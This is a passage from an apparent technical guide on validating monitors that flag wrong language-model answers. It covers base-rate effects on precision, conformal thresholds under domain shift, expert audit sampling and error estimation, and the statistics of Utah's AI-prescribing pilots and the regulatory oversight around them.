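Precision can change even if a monitor catches the same share of wrong answers and flags the same share of right ones everywhere. If r is recall, f is the share of right answers that the monitor flags, and π is the base rate, then:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Gemma's answers were wrong 27.3% of the time on average across the nine medical datasets that Jafar and colleagues used, ranging from 6.2% to 71.5%. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 answers at each of these rates if a monitor flagged 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones.

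| Error rate | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Precision | Share of unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2% | 50 of 62 | 94 of 938 | 35% | 1.4% |
| 27.3% | 218 of 273 | 73 of 727 | 75% | 7.7% |
| 71.5% | 572 of 715 | 29 of 285 | 95% | 36% |

At the lowest error rate, about two flags in three are false alarms. A reviewer who checks these flags will learn that most are false and may start approving answers without reading them. If the reviewer dismisses half the flags unread, the system stops only 40% of the errors, although the monitor still flags 80%. For this reason, Trębacz and colleagues accepted that OpenAI's code reviewer would miss some bugs.

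A stricter threshold could stop more errors in practice, because reviewers would have more reason to read each flag. If the monitor flagged 60% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones, precision at the lowest error rate would be 66%. To reach 75% precision while still catching 80% of errors, it would have to flag fewer than 2% of right answers.

At the highest error rate, nearly every flag is correct, but more than a third of the unflagged answers are wrong. This is a problem for operators who, like Phillips and colleagues, choose a threshold by limiting the share of unflagged answers that are wrong. A threshold that kept this share below 8% on the average dataset would let it rise to 36% on the hardest one.

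In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) tested how thresholds transfer between question sets with very different error rates. Four small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters) each answered 50 questions from each of three sets. They got 2.5% wrong on ARC-Challenge (school science questions), 74% on Natural Questions (real Google searches) and 93% on TruthfulQA. For each of six detection methods, Cherif chose the threshold with the best F1 score on one set and used it on all three. The table gives the average F1 scores. The last row, calculated from the error rates, shows the score for flagging every answer.

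| Threshold chosen on | ARC-Challenge | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Natural Questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Flag everything | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Cherif concludes that these results depend mainly on how often errors occur, rather than on which method detects them, and that each domain needs its own threshold. The last row supports the first conclusion. Flagging everything would have scored higher on each of the two high-error sets than using the other's threshold, although these thresholds appear to transfer well. On ARC-Challenge, the thresholds from the high-error sets scored barely higher than flagging everything.

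The experiment provides less evidence about how a good monitor's thresholds would transfer, because the best of the six methods had an AUROC of only 0.69 on the three sets combined. Three methods gave right answers higher risk scores than wrong ones, and Cherif reversed their scores before comparing them. The ARC-Challenge results also depend on just five wrong answers.

### When the scores themselves shift

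Mishra and colleagues compared four writing styles. Half of the answers were wrong in every style, so the comparison shows how scores can shift when the base rate stays the same. Their probe estimates the probability that an answer is right, so a monitor built on it flags answers that score below a cutoff. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, with the two columns of flagged answers calculated from the published accuracies and F1 scores at a cutoff of 0.5.

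| Style | AUROC | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.81 | 74% | 26% | 0.64 |
| Patient | 0.73 | 78% | 49% | 0.97 |
| Clinical note | 0.68 | 35% | 16% | 1.00 |
| Colloquial | 0.70 | 81% | 55% | 0.04 |

The ranking was still useful in the unfamiliar styles, but the fixed cutoff missed about two-thirds of the errors in clinical notes and flagged more than half of the correct answers in colloquial text. Gemma-3-4B's probe flagged 89 of the 100 correct answers in clinical notes.

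The swings in the best cutoff are less reliable. Mishra and colleagues chose each cutoff on the same 200 statements they used to test it. Many scores were also close to 0 or 1, so a large change in the cutoff may alter few decisions. For Llama-3-8B, using the best cutoff instead of 0.5 raised accuracy by only 3 to 6 points.

Mishra and colleagues also measured calibration for all 16 combinations of four models and four styles. The average expected calibration error was 0.341. Platt scaling, the two-parameter adjustment that Gros and Devanbu used on code, reduced it to 0.135. Isotonic regression, which can fit any non-decreasing step function and therefore needs more data, reduced it only to 0.234. Mishra and colleagues fitted each adjustment on half of the 200 held-out statements, so an operator who copied this method would need about 100 labelled statements for each style, though the study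 does not establish that number as a minimum.

After Platt scaling, only one of the 16 combinations had an error below 0.05, the usual standard for good calibration. Some of the remaining error may be noise, because the researchers measured it on the other 100 statements, split into ten bands of ten. With so few statements in each band, even a perfectly calibrated monitor would show an error of about 0.10 by chance.

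Rescaling can't correct a bad ranking. On one statistics question, the probe assigned a wrong answer a 1.000 probability of being correct and the right answer 0.003. Platt scaling changed these to 0.795 and 0.249, which are less extreme but still in the wrong order.

The rescaled probabilities also assume that half of all answers are wrong, as in the test. An operator who knows the local error rate can correct for this. For example, a risk of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. In a clinic where 6.2% of answers are wrong, the operator multiplies those odds by 0.062/0.938, which gives 0.26 to 1, or a risk of 21%. The correction works only if right and wrong answers each get the same range of scores in the clinic as in the test. In the Mishra study, these ranges changed even between writing styles.

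### How a conformal threshold works

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use labelled examples to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, use it to guarantee a monitor's recall. An operator who wants to miss at most 10% of wrong answers could do the following:

1. Collect 99 answers that are known to be wrong.
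2. Have the monitor score them, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Use the tenth-lowest score as the threshold.
4. Flag every new answer that scores at or above it.

Suppose the model now gives another wrong answer, making 100 with the 99 known ones. If it comes from the same distribution as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. The monitor misses it only if it takes one of the ten lowest places, so the chance of a miss is at most 10%.

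With n wrong answers and a permitted miss rate of α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where:

k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. For a 5% miss rate with 99 wrong answers, k is 5. With fewer than nine wrong answers, k is 0 even for a 10% miss rate, and the operator must flag every answer to keep the guarantee.

The 10% miss rate is an average over the sets of 99 wrong answers the operator might have collected. With any particular set, the true miss rate will usually be between about 5% and 16%. To collect 99 wrong answers, the operator has to review about 360 answers if 27.3% of them are wrong, or about 1,600 if 6.2% are.

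The guarantee applies only to recall. A monitor that gave random scores would also meet it by flagging about 90% of answers, right or wrong. Because the method uses only wrong answers, a change in the error rate alone doesn't break the guarantee, but it will change precision.

### What a new domain breaks and what weighting repairs

The argument about the 100 places fails if wrong answers tend to score differently in the new domain. Suppose an operator sets the threshold on trivia errors, but the model's medical errors are worded more confidently, so 40% of them score below the threshold. The monitor then misses those 40% instead of 10%, and the operator can't detect the change from the scores.

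A different mix of familiar questions can also break the guarantee. If a monitor misses 4% of trivia errors and 16% of mathematics errors at its chosen threshold, it misses 10% overall when the two are equally common. If users start asking only about mathematics, it misses 16%.

Wang and colleagues tested whether a threshold carries over to a different mix of questions, using Llama-3-8B's answers to questions from TriviaQA and GSM8K. They set the threshold using errors from an equal mix of the two, then tested it on 100 different mixes. Average recall was roughly on target, but recall varied widely from one mix to another. To reduce the variation, they calculated a separate threshold for each new question, giving more weight to known errors on similar questions. Recall then stayed much closer to the target. But the calibration data included both kinds of question, so the experiment doesn't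 show that weighting works in a domain the operator has no labels from.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, set a threshold using multiple-choice questions in one subject and tested it on questions in another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. They tested 16 open models with a related form of conformal prediction, which selects a set of options that should contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. With the ordinary method, every model had some pairs where the sets contained the right answer well under 90% of the time, and several models fell short of 90% on more than half the pairs.

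Their repair uses unlabelled questions from the new subject. They train a classifier to tell old questions from new ones, then give each labelled old question a weight based on how much it resembles the new ones. If the two groups are the same size, the weight is:

w = P(new | question) / P(old | question)

An old question that the classifier considers 80% likely to be new has a weight of 4, while one it considers 20% likely has a weight of 0.25, so the first counts 16 times as much. The threshold is then the score that covers 90% of the total weight instead of 90% of the questions. To be cautious, Lin and colleagues also add an imaginary example with an infinite score and the largest weight found among the real examples.

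Weighting raised the median coverage for every model, and it helped most on the pairs where the ordinary method had fallen furthest short. But it also made the selected sets slightly larger.

If few of the old questions resemble the new ones, the method has little relevant data. Suppose 95 of 100 old questions have a weight of 0.1 and the other five have a weight of 10. Their weights add up to 59.5, and the imaginary example adds 10, which is about 14% of the new total. The real questions then hold only about 86% of the weight, less than the required 90%, so the method selects every option. For an error monitor, the equivalent would be to flag every answer.

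Weighting corrects for a change in which questions people ask, but not for a change in how the model's scores relate to its errors on similar questions. Lin and colleagues prove a guarantee that allows for the second change by subtracting a term from the 90%. The term grows as the scores in the two domains diverge, and an operator can't calculate it without labels from the new domain. A hospital could use weighting if its patients started asking more questions about cardiology, but it couldn't rely on it to show that a threshold set on trivia questions is safe for clinical notes.

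A guarantee can also fail when the domain hasn't changed. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four datasets. It varied only the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and the quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Either change could alter the scores enough to invalidate the old threshold, so an operator who compresses a model should set the threshold again.

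### Conformal thresholds on an unfamiliar task

Azizian and colleagues tested conformal thresholds on the kind of transfer where their probes had failed. They trained a probe on six of their seven datasets, set a threshold meant to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers, and tested both on the seventh. They compared the probe's default threshold with an ordinary conformal threshold and a multi-task version designed to keep its guarantee on a new task drawn from the same population of tasks.

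| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Right answers accepted, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Ordinary conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Multi-task conformal | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The ordinary conformal threshold met the goal on average and accepted slightly more right answers than the default did. But in a fifth of the tests, it accepted at least 47% of the wrong answers. An operator uses the monitor on one domain, so a good average over seven datasets offers little protection.

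The multi-task threshold stayed within the limit even at the 80th percentile, but it rejected about three-quarters of the right answers. If 27.3% of answers were wrong, as in the medical datasets, only about 31% of the answers it flagged would be wrong, so checking answers at random would work almost as well. Azizian and colleagues explain that when a probe ranks answers badly on a new task, a conformal method can limit the accepted errors only by rejecting most answers, both right and wrong.

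The multi-task guarantee also depends on an assumption that is hard to justify with so few tasks. To get enough tasks, Azizian and colleagues randomly split the calibration datasets into groups of 1,000 questions and treated each group as a task. Two groups from the same dataset differ much less than trivia differs from biology, so the groups provided little information about how much a truly new task might differ. A law firm or hospital would have the same problem if it calibrated a monitor on a few public question sets.

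## How to validate a monitor in a domain it was never trained on

Public question sets can't show how a monitor will perform on one hospital's notes or one law firm's briefs. Experts have to read the model's answers on those documents and mark the wrong ones. The procedure below starts with steps that need no local labels, because they can rule out a bad monitor before experts spend time on labeling. The later steps are needed to show that a monitor is good enough.

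| Step | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test on held-out public domains | The monitor relies on shortcuts or fails outside its training data | How it will do on local answers |
| 2. Compare unlabelled local answers with older ones | Local answers look different to the monitor | Whether more of them are wrong |
| 3. Plant known errors | The monitor misses a particular kind of error | How often it catches the model's own errors |
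| 4. Have experts label random samples | Recall, precision and the local error rate, within a margin | Performance on rare kinds of error |
| 5. Run the monitor silently | How many flags it raises in a normal week | How staff will respond to the flags |
| 6. Keep auditing after launch | Large changes in performance | Small changes, unless the samples are large |

### Tests on public data

If a builder splits one dataset at random, similar questions end up in both the training and test sets. The builder should instead leave a whole dataset out of training, along with any other dataset that shares its origins. Jafar and colleagues compared every pair of their nine medical datasets and found 29 pairs of nearly identical questions between two of them, both derived from the US medical licensing exam. They therefore ran an extra test that left out both datasets together, and the scores barely changed.

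Dubanowska and colleagues, who showed in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* that a one-line rule could nearly match the best detectors, propose guidelines for testing a new one. They ask researchers to define precisely what counts as an error, and then to do the following:

1. Compare the detector with trivial rules based on features of the training data.
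2. Compare it with a plain linear probe.
3. Train or tune it on one dataset and test it on another, even if it doesn't learn from labels, because its settings may still suit only one dataset.
4. Check that its scores obey simple logic.
5. See whether it can point to the part of the answer that is wrong.

A hospital could compare the monitor with trivial rules, such as flagging the longest answers or flagging every answer from the department with the most errors. If the monitor can't outperform such a rule, the hospital should use the rule instead.

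The linear probe is a harder baseline to beat. Dubanowska and colleagues' probes, at their best settings, scored 0.64 to 0.69 on RAGTruth's three tasks and beat the more elaborate ReDeEP on each.

An operator can test how the monitor handles logic by negating a statement and checking whether its risk score changes direction. Equivalent statements, such as "The patient takes neither aspirin nor warfarin" and "The patient doesn't take aspirin and doesn't take warfarin", should also get about the same score. Dubanowska and colleagues cite research in which negating the test sentences reduced one detector's accuracy to chance.

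### Estimating accuracy without labels

Most operators have plenty of unlabelled answers from their own domain. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) used such data to estimate how often a model is wrong, with a method they call average thresholded confidence.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 trivia questions and gets 200 wrong. The operator sorts the answers by the model's confidence and picks the threshold that leaves exactly 200 answers below it, whether or not those are the 200 wrong ones. The operator then applies the same threshold to 1,000 unlabelled answers from a hospital. If 350 fall below it, the estimated error rate is 35%.

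In tests on image and text classifiers, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But Garg and colleagues proved that no method of this kind can work for every change of domain, because the same unlabelled data can fit very different error rates.

In one example, a monitor tested on trivia flags 140 of the 200 wrong answers and 80 of the 800 right ones. In a clinic, it flags 400 of 1,000 unlabelled answers. The operator's estimate of how many clinic answers are wrong depends on what they assume has stayed the same between the two domains.

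| What stayed the same | Wrong answers in the clinic |
|---|---|
| The share of flagged answers that are wrong, and the share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 301 |
| The share of wrong answers that the monitor flags, and the share of right answers that it flags | 500 |
| The model's error rate | 200 |

The first row assumes covariate shift, in which 140/220 of the flagged answers and 60/780 of the unflagged ones are wrong. That gives 400 × 0.636 + 600 × 0.077, or 301 wrong answers. The second row assumes label shift, in which the monitor still flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. It would then flag 400 answers only if half of all answers were wrong. In the third row, the model is no worse than before, but something about clinical writing raises the risk scores. The unlabelled data can't show which row is true.

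Confident mistakes are a particular danger because they keep the estimated error rate low. A model that has learned false medical claims, for example, may repeat them with high confidence. A high estimate can prompt an operator to get expert labels quickly, but the operator still needs them when the estimate is low.

### Planting errors

An operator can also plant errors in local answers and see whether the monitor finds them. This takes some expert time, but much less than searching for natural errors when these are rare. A careful test has five steps:

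1. Start with real local answers that an expert has checked and found correct.
2. Choose the kinds of error from the organisation's own incident reports, and include omissions.
3. Plant one error in each answer, so that it's clear which error the monitor caught or missed.
4. Reword some other answers in the same way without making them false. If the monitor flags these too, it is probably detecting the rewording.
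5. Have a second expert confirm that each altered answer is wrong and each reworded one is still right.

The operator should then report recall separately for each kind of error. Some kinds are hard to plant convincingly. Liu and colleagues had the most trouble planting misrepresented holdings, so they added holdings that language models had misstated on their own.

Planted errors differ from natural ones in ways that affect the results. The model didn't write the planted error and may assign it a low probability, so a probe that reacts to unlikely text will do better on planted errors than on the model's own mistakes. Planted errors can't test semantic entropy in its basic form, because it scores new answers to the question, and changing a word in the old answer doesn't affect them. Planted errors are best suited to testing external checks, which compare the text with a source no matter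 who wrote it.

The person or model planting the errors may also choose mistakes that are easy to see, which could help explain why code reviewers did so much better on synthetic bugs than on real ones. Test designers often plant errors in half of the texts to get enough of them, so the precision they measure will be far higher than in ordinary use, where errors are rarer.

A monitor that misses most planted dose errors isn't ready for a hospital, and even one that catches them all still needs testing on errors the language model makes itself.

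### Auditing flagged and unflagged answers

Suppose a model has given 10,000 answers and the monitor has flagged 1,000 of them. Experts check a random 200 of the flagged answers and a random 300 of the unflagged ones.

| | All answers | Checked | Wrong among those checked | Estimated wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 600 |
| Unflagged | 9,000 | 300 | 6 (2%) | 180 |

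The monitor caught 600 of an estimated 780 wrong answers, so its recall is about 77%. Its precision is 60%, and the local error rate is 7.8%.

The recall figure is much less certain than it looks because it depends heavily on those six errors. With 6 errors in 300 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate is 0.74% to 4.3%. At those rates, the monitor would have missed between 66 and 387 errors, and its recall would be between 61% and 90%. The sample of flagged answers adds a little more uncertainty, and combining the extremes of both intervals widens the recall range to between 58% and 91%.

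To narrow the range, the operator should spend most of any extra time on unflagged answers. If experts checked 1,200 of them and found 24 errors, the estimate would still be 77%, but the range due to the unflagged sample would shrink to 69–84%.

The operator can also divide the unflagged answers into bands by risk score and check a larger share of those just below the threshold, where errors are probably more common. If experts check one answer in ten in a band, each error they find represents an estimated ten errors in that band. The lowest-scoring band still needs a decent sample, because confident errors and gaps in the monitor's coverage leave wrong answers there.

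Many organisations check only the answers that the monitor flags, because those are the ones that reach a reviewer. This measures precision but not recall. In all three cases below, experts who reviewed every flagged answer would find the same 600 errors.

| Errors among the 9,000 unflagged answers | Recall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 180 | 77% |
| 1,800 | 25% |

User complaints aren't enough to validate a monitor in a new domain. A patient may report an answer that sounds absurd, but probably won't notice a plausible dose that is slightly too high.

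An operator that uses the audit to choose a new threshold needs a fresh sample to measure how well that threshold works. The audit sample will make the new threshold look better than it is, because the operator chose the threshold to suit those particular answers.

### The rule of three

A monitor that catches every error in a small test may still miss some in use. If its true miss rate is p, and misses are independent, the chance that it catches all of n errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest miss rate that is still plausible:

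(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a monitor misses none of 60 errors, the operator can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that its miss rate is below about 5%. If it misses one, the limit rises to just under 8%. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% would take about 300 errors with no misses.

At a 6.2% error rate, experts would have to read about 970 answers to find 60 errors. They need to choose these answers without regard to the monitor's flags, because a sample of flagged answers contains none of the errors the monitor missed.

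The limit applies to errors as a whole. If wrong-patient errors make up 5% of the total, a sample of 60 errors will contain about three of them. Even if the monitor catches all three, its miss rate on wrong-patient errors could be as high as 63%.

The same reasoning applies to whole domains. A monitor that works in all eight domains its builder held out could still fail in up to 31% of similar domains. That figure assumes that the new domain is a random draw from the same population as the eight, which is hard to defend if the builder chose them because public data existed.

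### Getting more from expert labels

A language model can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but it makes mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that combines many machine predictions with a small number of true labels. Its confidence intervals are valid however bad the predictions are, although bad predictions make them wider.

Let g be 1 if the grader marks an answer as wrong and 0 if it doesn't, and let y be the expert's verdict on the same scale. The estimated error rate is:

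rate = average of g on the answers without expert labels + average of (y − g) on the answers with them

The second term corrects the grader's bias. In the audit, experts found six errors among 300 unflagged answers. Suppose a grader marks seven of these 300 as wrong, including five of the six real errors and two correct answers. It then grades the other 8,700 unflagged answers and marks 209 (2.4%) as wrong. The correction is (6 − 7)/300, or −0.33 percentage points, so the estimated error rate is 2.07%. This implies 186 missed errors and a recall of 76%.

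The estimate hardly changes, but it becomes more precise. The margin of error on the rate falls from about 1.6 percentage points to 1.2, as if experts had labelled 540 answers instead of 300. (With so few disagreements between the grader and the experts, these margins are themselves rough.)

A worse grader can make the estimate less precise than using the expert labels alone. If it marked six correct answers as errors instead of two, the margin would rise to about 1.8 points. When real errors are rare, even a few false alarms cancel the benefit of using the grader. *PPI++* (2023) presents a version of the method that automatically chooses how much weight to give the grader's predictions, so a poor grader has little effect on the estimate.

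Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, list three assumptions that the basic method needs:

- **The labelled answers come from the same population as the rest.** Experts who skip difficult cases break this assumption, and then an estimate from the expert labels alone is biased too.
- **The grader didn't learn from the labelled answers.** An operator who adjusts the grader's prompt until it agrees with the experts on those 300 answers will get an interval that is too narrow. Song, Kluger and colleagues call this mistake double-dipping.
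- **The grader has the information it needs for every answer.** If it needs the patient's chart, it must have the chart for the unlabelled answers as well.

### Estimating missed errors with two monitors

Capture–recapture is an old method for counting wild animals. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, release them and later make a second catch. The share of marked fish in the second catch roughly equals the fraction of the population they caught the first time.

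An operator can use two monitors in the same way. Suppose monitor A catches 60 real errors, monitor B catches 70, and 42 of these are the same. B caught 42 of A's 60 errors, or 70%, so B's recall is probably about 70%. If its 70 errors are 70% of the total, there are 100 errors altogether. The general formula is:

total errors ≈ (caught by A × caught by B) / caught by both

Experts need to confirm only the flagged answers, so the method is attractive when errors are rare. It requires both monitors to score the same answers, and the chance that monitor B catches an error must not depend on whether monitor A caught it. Monitors usually fail the second condition, as the earlier results on overlap showed.

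In Song's experiment with 150 planted errors, the estimate was a third too low. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 found by both, so the formula gives 56 × 64/35, or about 102 in total. An operator who trusted this estimate would have put Claude's recall at 55%, when it was actually 37%.

The method should work better with two very different monitors, such as a probe and a database check. Even then, it leaves out errors that neither monitor can detect, so the result is best treated as a minimum for the number of errors and therefore a maximum for each monitor's recall.

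### When the labels are wrong

All these calculations assume that the experts are right. If they wrongly marked even 1% of the sound answers in the audit as errors, about three of the six apparent errors among the 300 unflagged answers would not be real. The monitor would then have missed about 90 errors instead of 180, and its recall would be 87% instead of 77%.

Reviewers can also miss errors. This barely changes the recall estimate if they miss the same share in flagged and unflagged answers, but reviewers who can see the flags will probably read flagged answers more closely. If they found every error in the flagged answers but only two-thirds of those in the unflagged ones, the true recall would be 69%. The operator should therefore mix the two samples and hide the flags.

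In the first phase of a Utah pilot of Doctronic's AI, which renews existing prescriptions, a licensed practitioner had to authorise every request. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and referred the other 28% to physicians, who considered 69% of those referrals appropriate. A second physician's review raised physicians' agreement with the renewals from 91% to 97%.

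A referral works like a monitor's flag, so we can calculate recall from these figures. The table shows the result for 1,000 requests, assuming that any request the physicians would not have renewed needed a referral.

| | First review | After second review |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate referrals | 193 | 193 |
| Renewals that physicians disagreed with | 65 | 22 |
| Recall | 75% | 90% |

The AI's decisions are the same in both columns. If the second physician saw only the disagreements, the first physician may also have wrongly agreed with the AI in cases that nobody rechecked. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the reviewers worked for Doctronic, so an outside panel might have reached different verdicts.

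The severity of disagreements matters as well as their number. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports, on its page about the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that Doctronic rated the reported disagreements on a medical risk scale and none was above "minor-to-moderate risk". A hospital could rate a monitor's missed errors the same way, because missing one overdose is more serious than missing ten wrong dates.

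An operator who uses a model to grade answers should compare its grades with those of experts on a random sample, including answers the model marked as correct. The grader should not come from the same model family as the monitor, since the two may accept the same false claims, which would make the monitor look better than it is.

Another precaution is to check whether the conclusions hold under a different marking rule. In their reading-comprehension tests, Jafar and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it didn't match the reference exactly and its word-overlap score was below 0.50. They then repeated the analysis with cut-offs of 0.25 and 0.75, and once more with every inexact match counted as wrong.

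### Silent running, audits and drift

Before the monitor affects anyone, the operator can run it silently for a few weeks. The monitor scores live answers, but the system doesn't block anything and ordinary staff don't see the flags. This shows how many flags a normal week produces, how the flags differ between departments and whether the monitor is fast enough. It is also a good time for the expert audit, because the sample comes from real use.

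A silent trial can't show whether reviewers will read the flags carefully once there are hundreds of them. It also raises an ethical problem if the monitor flags a dangerous answer and nobody acts on it. A hospital could have one clinician review the highest-risk flags during the trial and deal with any real danger, while keeping the other flags hidden.

After launch, the audit should continue with random samples of both flagged and unflagged answers. If the system blocks flagged answers, it must keep copies so that auditors can check how many were correct.

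A monitor's performance can drift when, for example, the developer updates the model, a hospital changes its template for notes, or a court overturns a decision that a legal database still lists as good law. An operator can track the share of flagged answers and the spread of risk scores every day without labels. A sudden change in either is a reason to call in the experts, although stable scores don't prove that performance is stable.

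Small monthly audits detect only large changes. Suppose 2% of unflagged answers are wrong and experts check 100 of them a month. They will find two errors on average, or four if the rate doubles. But even if the rate hasn't changed, they will find four or more in about 14% of months. Over six months, the averages are 12 and 24, and chance rarely produces a difference that large. An operator should add up the results over time as well as looking at each month.

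When the underlying model is replaced with a new version, the monthly audit is not enough, and the operator should repeat the expert audit before relying on the monitor again. The new version may make different mistakes, and a probe trained on the old version's hidden states may not work on it at all.

### What Utah's pilot can establish

In October 2026, Nolla Health's AI began prescribing topical acne treatments in Utah. The 12-month pilot runs under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with two of the company's legal entities, and is not a state endorsement of the technology. The pilot tests an AI prescriber rather than an error monitor, but the statistics are the same. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages.

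| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect |

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

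Suppose each patient gets one prescription and physicians agree with 95 of the first 100. The true agreement rate could be from about 89% to 98%. An AI with a true rate of 90% would have a 6% chance of reaching the target, while one with a true rate of 95% would have a 38% chance of missing it. The second stage gives a more precise estimate. If physicians agreed with 475 of 500 prescriptions, the true rate would probably be between 93% and 97%.

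By the rule of three, no serious adverse events among 100 patients means the true rate is probably below 3%. Among 500 patients, the limit is 0.6%. Serious harm from acne creams should be much rarer than that with any competent prescriber, so this condition can reveal a disastrous system but can't distinguish a good one from a mediocre one. If the AI seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would still be a 61% chance of no serious harm in a group of 500. The first two stages can also be as short as four and eight weeks, which leaves little time for slow side effects to appear.

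An important strength of the third stage is that it includes a 10% sample as well as escalations and side effects, which resemble flagged answers. The sample covers cases that nobody flagged, provided that physicians draw it at random. But the sample may be too small. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions in a month and made a serious mistake in ten of them, a random sample of 100 would miss all ten about 35% of the time.

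In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical adviser, cites more than 10,000 cases the company tested beforehand. That is far more than the pilot's early stages can provide. Their value as evidence depends on how closely they resemble the cases of Utah patients who photograph their own faces at home.

Another Utah agreement has stricter targets. Legion's AI renews psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants, for patients who already take them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which physicians review before the prescriptions go out, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which physicians review afterwards. Legion can have at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. If it just met both targets, the true disagreement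 rate could still be as high as 4% after the first group and 1.7% after the second.

Whether a system meets these targets also depends on how physicians settle their disagreements. Doctronic's 91% agreement on first review would miss all of them, while its 97% after a second review would meet Nolla's but not Legion's.

### What regulators ask for

Auditing answers that the monitor didn't flag follows the same principle as guidance on supervising legal work. In *Effective supervision*, updated in June 2026, the Solicitors Regulation Authority for England and Wales accepts that a supervisor may check only a small sample of low-risk, standardised work. But the sample should include work that the junior colleague didn't ask the supervisor to look at.

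The SRA illustrates the danger with a fictional law firm that used a template to advise clients on their leases. When the housing developer changed its standard terms, nobody updated the template. The supervising partner looked at the team's work only when a paralegal asked about a difficult case, so the firm gave wrong advice for more than five years. In a second example, a claims firm fixes a similar problem by having supervisors pick live files at random from each case handler every month.

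Under the guidance, firms must also ensure that people review AI-assisted work appropriately, and an authorised individual remains responsible for it. The SRA doesn't prescribe a sample size or a minimum recall.

Solicitors have to check every citation in a court document, not just a sample. In *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice from August, the SRA tells them to be sure that every case they cite is genuine, relevant and verifiable, and that it supports their argument. It adds that relying on AI output would not excuse false citations. A firm whose monitor had 77% recall would miss almost a quarter of its wrong citations if it checked only the flagged ones. The monitor can still help a solicitor decide what to check first.

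In the United States, a hospital's monitor may count as a medical device. Federal law excludes some software that supports health professionals if it meets several conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A monitor that shows a doctor the conflicting line in a patient's chart meets this condition more easily than a probe that gives only a risk score.

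If the monitor is a medical device, refitting its probe or moving its threshold may require a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration. The law lets the agency approve a plan for such changes in advance. A manufacturer that expects to refit its monitor for each hospital could state in the plan how many local answers experts will label and what recall the refitted version must reach.
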